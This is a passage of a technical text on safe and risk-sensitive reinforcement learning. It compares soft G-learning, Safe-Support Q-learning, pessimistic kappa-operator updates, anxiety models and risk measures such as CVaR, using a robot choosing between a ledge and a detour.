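| β | Value of the tile | Probability of east (worth 10) | Probability of south (worth −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 4.10 | 45% | 2.2% |
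| 0.25 | 6.19 | 65% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 8.63 | 98% | about 0 |
| 10 | 9.86 | about 100% | about 0 |
| ∞ | 10 | 100% | 0 |

At β = 0, the value is the plain average and the target policy is ρ. As β grows, the largest term dominates the sum and the value approaches the maximum. With four actions, the value is never more than 1.386/β below the maximum, so G-learning becomes Q-learning in the limit. For any fixed β, Fox and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1, under the usual conditions on step sizes and visits. With a uniform ρ, π* is the softmax policy from the first section with temperature τ = 1/β. That section used the policy to describe how the agent acts while exploring, whereas G-learning uses it as the assumed policy for later actions when updating its estimates.

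A moderate β can also cancel the overestimation. With two actions worth 10 and 9 and errors of 1 in either direction, the mean of the two estimates averages 9.5 and their maximum averages 10.25. The soft value rises smoothly from 9.5 to 10.25 as β grows, and equals the correct 10 at about β = 2.5. Fox and colleagues use this argument to show that a suitable β always exists, but finding it would require knowing the true values. They instead let β grow in proportion to the number of updates, since the errors shrink as data accumulates.

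They tested this on an 8 × 8 grid with walls and random slides. The agent drew states and actions at random so that only the update rules differed. When the cost of each step was noisy, G-learning had less bias, smaller errors and better policies than Q-learning, double Q-learning and two other methods. A learner that kept β at zero did better than Q-learning at first in all three versions of the grid, but later fell behind because it was estimating the value of random behaviour.

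### The ledge with soft updates

On the ledge, a policy that excludes the fatal action pays ln(4/3)/β per step, or about 2.88/β over the ten steps. On the detour, all four actions work equally well, so the robot can act at random there and pay nothing. At the fork it therefore compares a cost of about 10 + 2.88/β with a cost of 12:

| β | Ledge, including the charge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 12 |
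| 0.25 | 21.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 12 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 12 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 12 |

The detour is better as long as β is below about 1.44. (At very low β, paying for precision is no longer worthwhile, and the ledge's cost approaches about 97, its cost for a robot that moves completely at random.)

Sarsa also leads the robot to the detour, but because it accounts for the falls that the robot's random actions cause. The soft calculation does not include the exploration rate ε. With β = 1, a robot with ε = 0.001 takes the detour, although the ledge would be better. With β = 2, a robot with ε = 0.1 takes the ledge and falls on more than one trip in five. The size of the penalty for a fall also hardly matters. Once the policy has effectively excluded the fatal action, the soft calculation subtracts the same amount whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000.

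With this charge, a harmless route can even rank below a deadly one. In a 10-step tunnel, one direction leads forward and the other three bump the robot gently into a wall, which wastes one step. At β = 1, the tunnel's soft cost is 20.6, because the robot must either incur the charge for precision or lose time bumping into walls. The ledge's soft cost is only 12.9. For a robot that explores with ε = 0.1, the actual costs are 10.8 for the tunnel and 31.1 for the ledge. Soft updates favour places where many actions are good. These places are often away from danger, but a safe place can also have few good actions, as the tunnel does.

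Soft Q-learning gives the agent a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for precision. With a uniform ρ and four actions, this adds a constant ln(4)/β to every step. The constant would not affect which route is better if both took equally long, but the detour takes 12 steps and the ledge takes 10. With the bonus, the detour is better up to β ≈ 2.8 instead of 1.44, partly because the agent is rewarded for taking longer.

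### How an off-policy learner avoided the cliff

Fox and colleagues also compared G-learning with Q-learning and Expected Sarsa on a cliff-walking grid. The agent received a penalty of 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, and it returned to the start after falling or reaching the goal. The discount factor was 0.95. All three agents explored with ε = 0.1 for 250,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

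As in the earlier cliff-walking experiments, Q-learning followed the edge and Expected Sarsa kept away from it. Fox and colleagues report that G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, and that its estimates approached the optimal values faster than those of the other two algorithms.

G-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of π* rather than that of the epsilon-greedy policy the agent follows. But while β is small, π* is nearly random and often falls when near the edge. Making π* precise enough to avoid falling would incur a penalty for deviating from the reference policy at every step there. Either way, tiles near the edge get low values. Tiles further up get higher values because random moves do little harm there, so the greedy action leads the agent towards them. The agent explores only a tenth of the time, so it acts much less randomly than the policy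 its values are based on.

The cliff experiment covers only this cautious stage, because β was one millionth of the number of updates and reached only 0.25 by the end. At that value, an action whose cost is 4 higher than another's is still 37% as likely under π*. A fall has a cost 4 higher than an ordinary step, before counting the lost progress, so the final target policy was still far from greedy.

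With this schedule, β would pass 1.44 after 1.44 million updates. A robot at the fork would then begin to prefer the ledge, whether or not it had stopped exploring. Expected Sarsa's caution fades only when ε does, but in G-learning the designer has to coordinate the schedules for β and ε. If β rises before ε falls, the robot returns to the ledge while it is still making random moves.

The designer must also choose how fast β rises. Fox and colleagues made five preliminary runs with different rates and kept the one with the lowest cost. They note that these runs can be short and that the chosen rate can carry over to similar tasks. Tuning this way is easy in a simulator, but a robot beside a real staircase could fall during the preliminary runs.

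### A safe policy as the reference

The reference policy does not have to be uniform. Fox and colleagues suggest using it for soft knowledge, for example by giving a low probability to moves into walls, which are usually but not always a waste of time. A designer can also give a low probability to moves that are likely to be dangerous.

Suppose ρ never steps off the ledge and gives each forward move there a probability of one third. Acting safely now adds no penalty, so the soft cost of the ledge is 10 at every β and the robot takes the ledge. This is the right choice if the robot also explores with ρ, because it never falls. If it explores with uniform random moves, the values are as misleading as Q*. A safe reference policy makes the values suitable for an agent that explores safely, but it does not by itself make exploration safe.

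Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, use the same safe policy for both purposes. They require training to avoid unsafe states entirely, whereas most safe-learning methods penalise or limit visits to them. The agent collects all its experience with a fixed behaviour policy π_b, which they assume stays within a known safe set of states. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must be random enough to try a variety of safe actions.

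In the first stage, the algorithm trains the Q-function with this target:

```
target = r + γ λ ln Σ_a π̃_b(a|s′) exp( Q(s′,a)/λ )

π̃_b(a|s) = (1 − η) π_b(a|s) + η/n
```

This is the G-learning target with λ = 1/β and the behaviour policy as the reference. The small number η (eta) gives each of the n actions a positive probability, which keeps the divergence finite. This adjustment affects only the calculation, and the agent still collects its data with π_b.

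In the second stage, the algorithm freezes the Q-function and derives a policy from it. With discrete actions, the policy gives each action a probability proportional to π̃_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ), so it favours high-value actions but stays close to the behaviour policy. With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, which the algorithm approximates by sampling. It then trains a second network to choose actions that have high values and are likely under π_b.

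Lim and colleagues needed the reference policy because an agent that never sees an accident has no evidence that anything is dangerous. In a Q-table, the entry for stepping off the ledge would stay at its starting value, say 0. The real moves on the ledge are worth between −1 and −10, so Q-learning would use 0 as the maximum on every tile, and its greedy policy would be to step off.

The reference policy reduces this problem but may not remove it. With λ = 1, η = 0.01 and no discounting, the soft target for the first ledge tile is −5.5 instead of −10, and the derived policy steps off that tile 63% of the time. With λ = 5, it steps off 1.7% of the time. A designer could avoid the problem by starting untried entries well below any possible return, or by removing unsafe actions from the final policy.

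### What the safe-support experiments found

Lim and colleagues first tested their method on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes in the ice. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, and falling into a hole brings no penalty. Because no reward is negative, an untried action's value of 0 is never higher than the value of an action the agent has tried. One behaviour policy used hand-written rules that gave zero probability to moves leading into holes, and another imitated a dataset of safe trips. Q-learning and the new method both learned policies that outperformed the behaviour policy they learned from. The new method learned faster, varied less between runs, and gave lower values to states near the holes.

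The researchers also used CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 500. An episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and they counted any tilt above 9 degrees as unsafe. For the behaviour policy, they trained a neural network to imitate a standard feedback controller and added randomness. They ran each method with five random seeds.

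With only two actions, left and right, most comparison methods failed to learn or were unstable, while the new method reached the best possible return. Among policies that reached a return of 500, those from the new method had the smallest average maximum tilt in every setting. Among policies with returns near 500, those from the new method also had the lowest share of episodes with an unsafe tilt in almost every setting. This share was sometimes above zero, so staying within a safe set during training did not guarantee safety afterwards.

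The method did worse when actions were continuous and the behaviour policy was learned by imitation from a dataset. Its value estimates became inaccurate, and its policies were so cautious that they earned low returns. Some comparison methods did better by extrapolating to actions missing from the data. Lim and colleagues attribute the weak results to errors in the imitated policy, and describe a trade-off between safety and performance when that policy is imperfect.

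This approach depends on starting with a behaviour policy that is both safe and varied. Engineers have good controllers for balancing a pole, and a person can list the dangerous moves on a 16-tile grid. But writing such a policy for a robot in an unfamiliar building would require knowing where the stairs are. Variety can also conflict with safety. A robot learns little about other routes from a controller that always follows the middle of the corridor, but adding noise may take the robot closer to the edge.

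If π_b had no chance of reaching an unsafe state, any policy restricted to actions that π_b might take would also be safe, because π_b could follow every path open to that policy. This guarantee doesn't hold if π_b has even a very small chance of reaching an unsafe state. For example, if a controller takes a risky shortcut on one trip in 1,000, a learner that discovers the shortcut is faster could take it on every trip for a total penalty of only λ ln 1,000, or about 6.9λ, per trip.

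### Thin data and danger

Similar formulas appear in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything new. This makes overestimation harder to correct, because an agent that can act will eventually try an action it overrates and discover that it is worse than expected, while an offline agent cannot.

Conservative methods keep the learned policy close to the data. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions outside the range of the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions that a model of the recorded behaviour would produce. Lim and colleagues, who compared their own method with both on CartPole, point out that such methods are meant to make estimates reliable when data is limited. The recorded data may include accidents, and these methods do not guarantee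 that the learned policy will stay in a safe region.

If a robot with ε = 0.1 makes 10,000 trips along the ledge, about 2,240 end in a fall, so the log of these trips contains roughly 200 to 250 examples of stepping off each tile and thousands of moving forward. With this much data on both actions, a conservative learner would adjust their values little. It correctly estimates that stepping off is worth −100 and that the ledge is worth −10 to a robot that never steps off. It therefore chooses the ledge at the fork, and if it keeps exploring at the same rate, it falls as often as the robot in the log.

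Now suppose the corridor has an empty storeroom beside it that no logged trip enters. The storeroom is harmless, but the conservative learner gives it a low value because it has no data on the room. Ten recorded visits would start to correct that value, whereas the robot's random moves along the ledge would be just as harmful after ten thousand more trips there.

Safe-Support Q-learning deliberately leaves dangerous actions out of its data, so missing data can be a sign of danger. But the behaviour policy may also have left out the storeroom only because its designer never thought of it. The learner can't distinguish the storeroom from the stairs, which were left out because they are dangerous, so it avoids both.

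## Pessimistic values that expect occasional bad actions

With soft updates, the size of the penalty for a fall hardly affects the robot's choice of route. A designer who wants it to count can put the worst action into the learning target directly. The update then replaces Q-learning's maximum with a weighted average of the highest and lowest estimates in the next state:

```
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ ( (1 − κ) max_b Q(s′,b) + κ min_b Q(s′,b) ) − Q(s,a) ]
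```

The weight κ (kappa) is the assumed probability that the next action will be the worst one available. At κ = 0 the rule is Q-learning, and at κ = 1 it computes values as if every later action will be the worst.

In the earlier example, the robot moves east and arrives on a tile where the four actions are worth 10, 6, 3 and −20. With κ = 0.1, that tile is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the estimates of 6 and 3 don't affect this value. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, so the estimate for moving east rises from 4 to 4.33, compared with 5 under Q-learning and 4.77 under Expected Sarsa with ε = 0.1.

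### From Gaskett's rule to the κ-operator

Chris Gaskett proposed this update in 2003 as **β-pessimistic Q-learning**. (His β is the κ used here and is unrelated to the β in G-learning.) *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes it as a compromise between Q-learning and a worst-case method that Matthias Heger published in 1994. Heger's method keeps the lowest target observed for each action, so one unlucky outcome lowers an estimate permanently. Gaskett tested it on a cliff grid with random movements and found that its extreme pessimism did more harm than good. At β = 0.5, Gaskett's own method was about as pessimistic, but its agent sometimes reached the goal and Heger's did not.

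Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, extended the idea to systems such as power grids and traffic networks, where a component may occasionally fail or an attacker may take it over. Their **κ-operator** assumes that one of several controllers will choose the next action:

```
V_κ(s) = Σ_i p(σ_i|s) Σ_a σ_i(a|s) Q(s,a)
```

Each σ_i is a controller, and p(σ_i|s) is the probability that it is in charge in state s. One controller is the agent's own policy, and the designer supplies the others and the probabilities. If the only other controller always picks the worst action, the formula gives Gaskett's rule. If it picks uniformly at random, the formula gives the Expected update of Shani and colleagues. The other controller could also represent a jammed steering motor that always turns left.

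Klima and colleagues study two versions with an attacker that picks the worst action. **Q(κ)** combines the attacker with a greedy policy, as in the update above. **Expected Sarsa(κ)** combines it with the agent's epsilon-greedy policy:

```
V_κ(s) = (1 − κ) Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + κ min_a Q(s,a)
```

Both versions define the attacker by the agent's own estimates, so the agent needs only one table of values. It can also prepare for attacks before it has experienced any, which matters if the first real attack could be disastrous.

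Even when training involves no attacks, a pessimistic value function still needs a reasonable estimate of how bad the worst action is. An epsilon-greedy agent in a cliff-walking grid gets this estimate through accidents, by falling off the cliff while exploring. If the ledge robot had never fallen, its untested value for stepping off could again make that action look like the best one instead of the worst.

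### Why the estimates converge

The argument for Sarsa's single limit under rank-based exploration also applies here. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most d in every entry, the weighted averages of their best and worst values also differ by at most d. For example, if one table has 10 and −20 in a state and the other has 9 and −18, the largest difference is 2. With κ = 0.1, the averages are 7 and 6.3, which differ by 0.7.

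An operator that never increases differences in this way is called a non-expansion. With such an operator and a discount factor below 1, the pessimistic Bellman equation has only one solution. Szepesvári and Littman had already proved that Q-learning converges with any non-expansion in place of the maximum, under the usual conditions on rewards, step sizes and visits. Klima and colleagues apply this result to the κ-operator.

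For a fixed κ, Q(κ) converges to a robust Q-function. This function gives the expected return of an action if the agent then acts as well as it can, but at each later step an opponent takes control with probability κ and picks the worst action. The agent therefore plans for repeated attacks.

If κ instead shrinks to zero during learning, Q(κ) converges to Q*. Its target differs from Q-learning's by γκ times the gap between the best and worst estimates in the next state, which goes to zero as κ does. For Expected Sarsa(κ) to reach Q*, exploration must also fade, as ordinary Sarsa requires. With κ and ε both fixed, it converges to a robust Q-function that accounts for both attacks and exploration. Klima and colleagues suspect that it also converges when κ stays fixed and ε fades, but they leave the question open.

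The fixed-κ proof requires a discount factor γ below 1. Klima and colleagues used γ = 1 in all their experiments, so the proof does not cover the tasks they tested.

### Pessimism on the ledge

At κ = 0.1, the pessimistic calculation includes a 10% chance of a fall on each of the ten ledge steps. An attempted step costs 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 on average. By the same calculation as before, the robot attempts about 6.51 steps on average:

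```
pessimistic ledge cost = 10.9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1  ≈  71.0
```

All four actions on the detour are equally good, so the detour's best and worst values are the same and its cost stays at 12. The robot takes the detour, as it does under Sarsa with ε = 0.1. But the pessimistic calculation overstates the cost of the ledge because it treats every bad action as fatal, when only one random action in four is. The true cost of the ledge to a robot with ε = 0.1 is 31.1.

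| κ | Pessimistic cost of the ledge | Exploration rate ε with the same true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 19.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.025 | 31.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 47.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 71.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 92.8 | 0.8 |

The detour is the better route once κ exceeds about 0.0021. Unlike soft updates, this calculation depends heavily on the penalty for a fall. If the penalty were 1,000, the value of the ledge route would be about −657 at κ = 0.1.

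A designer could make the pessimistic values accurate for an exploring robot on this ledge by setting κ to a quarter of ε. That conversion fails elsewhere, because the right value of κ depends on how many actions are bad and how bad they are. Setting the two targets equal in a state gives:

```
κ = ε × (max Q − mean Q) / (max Q − min Q)
```

κ should be about 0.34ε beside the stairs, where the actions are worth 10, 6, 3 and −20, and 0.75ε in the tunnel from the previous section, where three of the four directions waste a step. With four actions that are not all equally good, the ratio κ/ε always lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so setting κ = ε overstates the harm from uniform exploration.

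Whether this changes the robot's behaviour depends on the alternatives. Suppose the detour took 50 steps instead of 12. A robot with ε = 0.1 would do better on average by taking the ledge, with an expected return of −31.1 compared with −50 for the detour. With pessimistic values at κ = 0.1, it would still take the detour, which would lower its expected return by 18.9 per trip.

The same values would be correct if a faulty motor took the robot over the edge on one step in ten. A designer should choose κ according to what might override the agent and how often, and account for ordinary exploration separately. Expected Sarsa(κ) does this by including both κ and the exploration rate ε. With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the chance of a fall per step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 12.25%, and the penalty for taking the ledge is about 78.2.

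### Cliff walking with an attacker

Klima and colleagues tested their methods on the cliff-walking grid that van Seijen and colleagues had used, and compared them with Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa. All agents explored with ε = 0.1, and the pessimistic agents used κ = 0.1. The researchers measured the average return over the first 100 episodes in 300 runs and over 100,000 episodes in 10 runs.

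The agents trained in three versions of the environment. In the first, every action they chose took effect. In the second, a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. In the third, an attacker replaced the chosen action 10% of the time with the one that had the lowest Q-value in that state.

The pessimistic methods did best over the first 100 episodes, especially under attack. Their greater weight on bad actions may explain part of this early advantage. Once an agent has learned that one move from a tile leads over the cliff, Q(κ) gives that move a weight of 10% in the tile's value. Expected Sarsa gives it only 2.5%, so the danger lowers the values of earlier tiles less.

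Over 100,000 episodes, the pessimistic methods beat Q-learning and Sarsa and did at least as well as Expected Sarsa. They had little room to improve on Expected Sarsa because it already learns to keep away from the cliff at ε = 0.1, and the grid offers few safer routes. The routes along the three rows above the cliff take 13, 15 and 17 moves, and an agent in the top row can't get any further from the cliff, however pessimistic its values are.

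### Two agents and one robot

Klima and colleagues also built a puddle world to give the agents more routes to choose from. Two agents jointly move one robot from the top-left corner of a grid to the bottom-right. One can stay still, move up or move down. The other can stay still, move left, or move right by one or two tiles. Each move has a reward of −1. Stepping into a puddle has a reward of −100 and sends the robot back to the start.

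The agents share a table with a value for each combination of their actions, and at most one of them comes under attack at a time. The pessimistic value of a state is:

```
V_κ = (1 − κ) max_a₁ max_a₂ Q  +  (κ/2) min_a₁ max_a₂ Q  +  (κ/2) min_a₂ max_a₁ Q
```

With probability 1 − κ, both agents choose well. Otherwise, the attacker picks a bad action for one of them, and in the formula the other makes the best possible response. For instance, if the attacker moves the robot down towards a puddle, the other agent may be able to get it past by moving it two tiles right.

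In a further experiment, all the methods were trained for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then tested over 50,000 trials with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2 per state, with κ set to the true attack probability each time. On the cliff, the pessimistic methods compared well with the others but sometimes only matched Sarsa or Expected Sarsa. In the puddle world they did clearly better, and Q(κ) was the best method at every attack rate.

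Even at κ = 0.001, Q(κ) learned a safer path through the puddle world than Q-learning did, and the two paths were equally long. Q* gives equally short routes the same value, and a very small κ can break such ties in favour of the safer route without adding steps.

Finally, Klima and colleagues kept κ at 0.1 and varied the true attack probability around it. The pessimistic methods still did better than the others in most cases. In the puddle world they beat all the alternatives, and on the cliff they did about as well as Sarsa, whose results varied widely between runs. This suggests that κ doesn't have to match the true attack probability exactly, at least when attacks are fairly common.

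These tests favour the pessimistic methods because the attacker behaves exactly as their target assumes. Using the wrong κ changes how often attacks happen, but not what the attacker does. A motor that always turned left would be a harder test, since turning left is the worst action in some places and the best in others.

### When every route looks bad

The main objection to a fixed κ is that its effect compounds. At κ = 0.1, the calculated chance of completing ten steps without a bad action is 35%, and over 50 steps it falls to about 0.5%. A probability that seems modest for one step can make disaster look nearly certain over a long task, even if nothing ever overrides the agent.

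Suppose the ledge is 24 steps long. With κ = 0.1, the estimated cost of stepping forward from the first tile is 100.3. Stepping off costs 100, so the greedy action is to step off immediately. If nothing interfered, the robot could have walked to the goal at a cost of 24. (An accurate forecast can also favour stepping off if the ledge is long enough. For a robot that keeps exploring with ε = 0.1, this happens at 51 steps.)

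Pessimism can also stop an agent where nothing is dangerous. On an unbounded open floor, the worst action is usually to move directly away from the goal. The agent then expects to gain one tile with probability 1 − κ and lose one with probability κ, so its expected progress per step is 1 − 2κ. It therefore estimates that a goal n steps away will take n/(1 − 2κ) steps, which is 25% longer at κ = 0.1 and five times as long at κ = 0.4. At κ = 0.5, expected progress is zero. A cliff adds to the problem, which may be why Gaskett's agent with β = 0.5 reached the goal only some of the time.

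One remedy is to choose κ according to the length of the task. A κ of about 0.0002 gives about a 10% chance of at least one bad action in 500 steps. For a ten-step task, a κ of about 0.01 gives the same chance. A discount factor also limits the compounding by reducing the weight of distant steps.

Another remedy is to let κ vary between states, which the κ-operator already allows. Suppose the robot can lose its footing only on the first four tiles of the 24-step ledge. With κ = 0.1 on those tiles and zero elsewhere, the ledge has a pessimistic cost of 50.6, and the robot steps forward instead of stepping off. The designer has to know where the danger is, as with exploration rates that vary between states. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) identifies having to specify the degree of pessimism as a practical limitation of these methods.

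In a third approach, the agent is pessimistic when choosing an action but not when updating values. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) does this for an agent whose observations an attacker can falsify. The agent considers every state it might be in and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. An earlier method also used this worst case in its learning target, while the new one uses a greedy target.

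A similar change to Q(κ) would stop pessimism from compounding, but it would also remove the reason to take the detour. The robot is not yet in danger at the fork, so the risk further along the ledge affects its choice only through the learning target. With a greedy target, the values at the fork would again be −10 and −12.

### Anxious avoidance in people

Psychologists have used the same equation to model people who avoid situations long before any threat is close. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) argue that a danger is less of a threat now if people can avoid it later. For example, pedestrians can avoid cars by following traffic signals, so staying indoors gives them little extra protection. The researchers propose that some anxious people expect to fail at this later avoidance, and they represent that belief with Gaskett's mixture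 of best and worst actions.

Zorowitz and colleagues simulated an open grid with one rewarding square and one harmful square. They report the weight of the best action, which is 1 − κ. At κ = 0, every square except the harmful one has a positive value, even those right beside it. At κ = 0.5, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square, and at κ = 1 they spread further and the agent takes a longer way round. The agent always takes the action it ranks highest, so its belief that it will later act badly is false, whereas an exploring robot's forecast of its own random moves can be accurate.

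The model also reproduces behaviour in a laboratory task in which people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon. Each pump earns more but raises the chance that the balloon will burst and they will lose the money. Like more anxious people, more pessimistic agents stop earlier, because they expect that if they continue, they will later fail to stop in time.

An experiment with virtual predators gives more specific support. Fung and colleagues found in 2019 that people with higher trait anxiety fled earlier from slow predators, but not from fast ones that attacked immediately. Zorowitz and colleagues argue that this fits their model, because doubts about later choices matter only when there is time to make those choices.

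Other evidence points to a different cause of avoidance. In an online study of 372 people, *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* found that participants who felt more anxious during the task avoided options associated with punishment, even when this reduced their total reward. Greater sensitivity to punishment relative to reward best explained this avoidance in the researchers' model, and they replicated the finding with 627 more people.

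The two explanations predict different behavior when a person can reliably avoid the danger later. Greater sensitivity to punishment is like a larger penalty for falling off the ledge. Under Q*, even a tenfold penalty would leave the robot's route unchanged, because Q* is calculated as if the robot never steps off. If the robot were pessimistic about its later actions, it would take the detour even with the original penalty.

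## Risk-sensitive values and the spread of returns

Every Q-function so far averages over what the environment might do, so a 5% chance of losing 60 counts the same as a certain loss of 3. A **risk-sensitive value** replaces this average with a statistic that gives bad outcomes more weight. The rewards and the assumption about the agent's later actions stay the same.

Suppose the robot can reach another floor by lift or by ramp. The ramp always gives a return of −12. The lift usually gives −8, but on one trip in 20 it gets stuck and the return is −60. The lift's average return is −10.6, so Q* favours it. A designer might accept an average return 1.4 lower to avoid ever getting −60, and each of the four statistics below can lead the robot to take the ramp.

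### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson applied **exponential utility** to Markov decision processes in 1972. It gives an uncertain return G the value:

```
value = −(1/λ) ln E[ exp(−λ G) ]
```

The positive number λ (lambda) sets the degree of risk aversion. The exponential grows so fast as returns get worse that rare large losses can dominate the average. For the lift at λ = 0.05, the formula gives a cost of 17.7, so the robot takes the ramp. As λ approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average.

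*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) shows that for small λ, the value is close to the mean return minus λ/2 times the return's variance. At λ = 0.05, this approximation gives the lift a cost of only 13.8, because variance doesn't measure how lopsided the outcomes are.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so without discounting this value splits into one-step updates. With discounting, the next state's return G enters as γG, which has the same effect as replacing λ by γλ at each step. After 20 steps at γ = 0.9, the agent applies only 12% of its original risk aversion, so the best action in a state can depend on how long ago the episode began.

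Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, raised this objection and added that exponential utility had no matching algorithm that could learn without a model of the environment. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, supply one for a modified problem that Evan Porteus proposed in 1975, in which λ stays the same at every step:

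```
Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/λ) ln Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) exp( −λ γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) )
```

The average over next states is inside a logarithm, so a single observed transition does not give an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. One of the paper's two algorithms uses a second table to track this average, and the other learns exp(−λQ) directly. Both converge with probability 1, but the policy they find only minimises an upper bound on the original exponential cost, so it may not be the best policy for the original problem.

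Thoppe and colleagues illustrate the effect with γ = 0.9 and a choice between two actions. The safe action earns 0 and leaves the state unchanged. The risky one earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. The ordinary optimal value is slightly higher for the risky action, at 0.92, than for the safe one, at 0.83. In their risk-sensitive version, the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one −47.6.

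### The worst tenth and the worst case

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average outcome in a stated worst fraction f of cases. For returns, one can write it as:

```
CVaR_f(G) = max_z { z − (1/f) E[ max(z − G, 0) ] }
```

The best z is the cut-off between the worst fraction f of outcomes and the rest. With f = 0.1, half of the lift's worst tenth are stuck trips and half are normal trips, so the average cost is (60 + 8)/2 = 34. CVaR does not depend on outcomes better than the cut-off. If normal lift trips cost 5 instead of 8, the average for the worst tenth would improve only because some of those trips are in it.

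Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, went further and valued each action by its worst possible outcome:

```
Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min_s′ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)      over all s′ with P(s′|s,a) > 0
```

The minimum is over what the environment might do, and the maximum is over the agent's next action. The κ-operator in the previous section instead takes its minimum over the agent's own actions. Heger's criterion assigns the lift a penalty of 60 however rarely it gets stuck. Neuneier and Mihatsch object that an investment manager who followed this rule would never invest, because prices can always fall.

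### Unequal weights for good and bad surprises

Neuneier and Mihatsch wanted something between the average and the worst case. They changed neither the rewards nor the returns, but the size of Q-learning's corrections:

```
δ = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (1 − w) δ     if δ > 0
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (1 + w) δ     if δ < 0
```

The temporal-difference error δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent expected. The weight w lies between −1 and 1. In the source paper, this weight is κ, which is unrelated to the κ in the previous section. At w = 0 the rule is Q-learning, and a positive w makes the agent respond more strongly to disappointments.

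Suppose the robot's estimate for the lift is −10.6, the true average. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a normal trip raises the estimate by 0.13 and a stuck one lowers it by 7.41. Normal trips are 19 times as common, but that isn't enough to offset the stuck ones, so the estimate drifts down. It settles at an average of −15.1, where the weighted surprises cancel out, so the robot takes the ramp.

Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that the rule converges under the usual conditions when values are stored in a table, although learning slows down as w approaches 1 or −1. They tested it on an artificial share price that tended to rise but became more likely to crash as it got higher. The ordinary agent (w = 0) bought shares over a wide range of prices. At w = 0.9, the agent bought in only five of the possible situations, and in the worst-case limit it never bought. In 10,000 simulated runs from a price at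 which a crash was likely, agents with w = 0.2 and w = 0.4 made fewer losses than the ordinary agent, and their gains were not significantly different.

The pair published a fuller account in 2002. Shen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rule's two weights with a general utility function applied to δ and proved that Q-learning still converges. Their version fitted people's choices significantly better than ordinary Q-learning did. Delétang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that the original rule does not correspond exactly to exponential utility, and they derive a different update that does when returns are normally distributed.

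### Learning the whole distribution

An agent can also learn the full distribution of returns for each action and choose a statistic afterwards. **Distributional reinforcement learning** replaces the single number Q(s, a) with a random return Z(s, a), which satisfies its own Bellman equation:

```
Z(s,a)  has the same distribution as  r + γ Z(s′,a′)
```

The agent must store this distribution in a finite form, commonly as a set of quantiles, such as the returns that 10%, 20% and 30% of outcomes fall below. To learn the 10% quantile, the agent raises its estimate by 0.1α whenever a sampled target is higher and lowers it by 0.9α whenever a target is lower. The estimate stops drifting when one target in ten is below it. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) combines quantiles with a risk measure and proves that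 its operator has only one solution, which is a distribution of cumulative costs.

Calculating the CVaR of a whole episode is easy given a policy's return distribution, but finding the policy with the best CVaR is much harder, because the worst tenth of episodes from the start is not made up of the worst tenth from each later state.

Suppose that on one day in ten, a flat battery costs the robot 100 before it reaches the lift. At the start of the day, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of exactly these delayed days. Only their average cost matters, so the best plan after a delay is to take the lift, for an average total of 110.6 instead of 112 by the ramp. But when the robot reaches the lift, it applies the same criterion to what can still happen. In the worst tenth of those outcomes, the lift costs 34 and the ramp 12, so the ranking reverses and the robot takes the ramp.

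A one-step update cannot represent the original plan, because the value of the lift depends on whether the robot has already had a delay. The designer can add the accumulated cost to the state, but the table then needs an entry for every combination of position and accumulated cost. Neuneier and Mihatsch mention this drawback for risk-sensitive methods that put past returns into the state.

### Applying a risk measure at every step

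The usual alternative is to apply the risk measure at every step to the next state's value, computed by the same rule. A criterion that avoids such reversals in its rankings is called **time-consistent**. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) describes an earlier result that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent risk measure must have this nested form. If the measure's value also depends only on the current state, it is a Markov risk measure, and the agent can use a Bellman equation.

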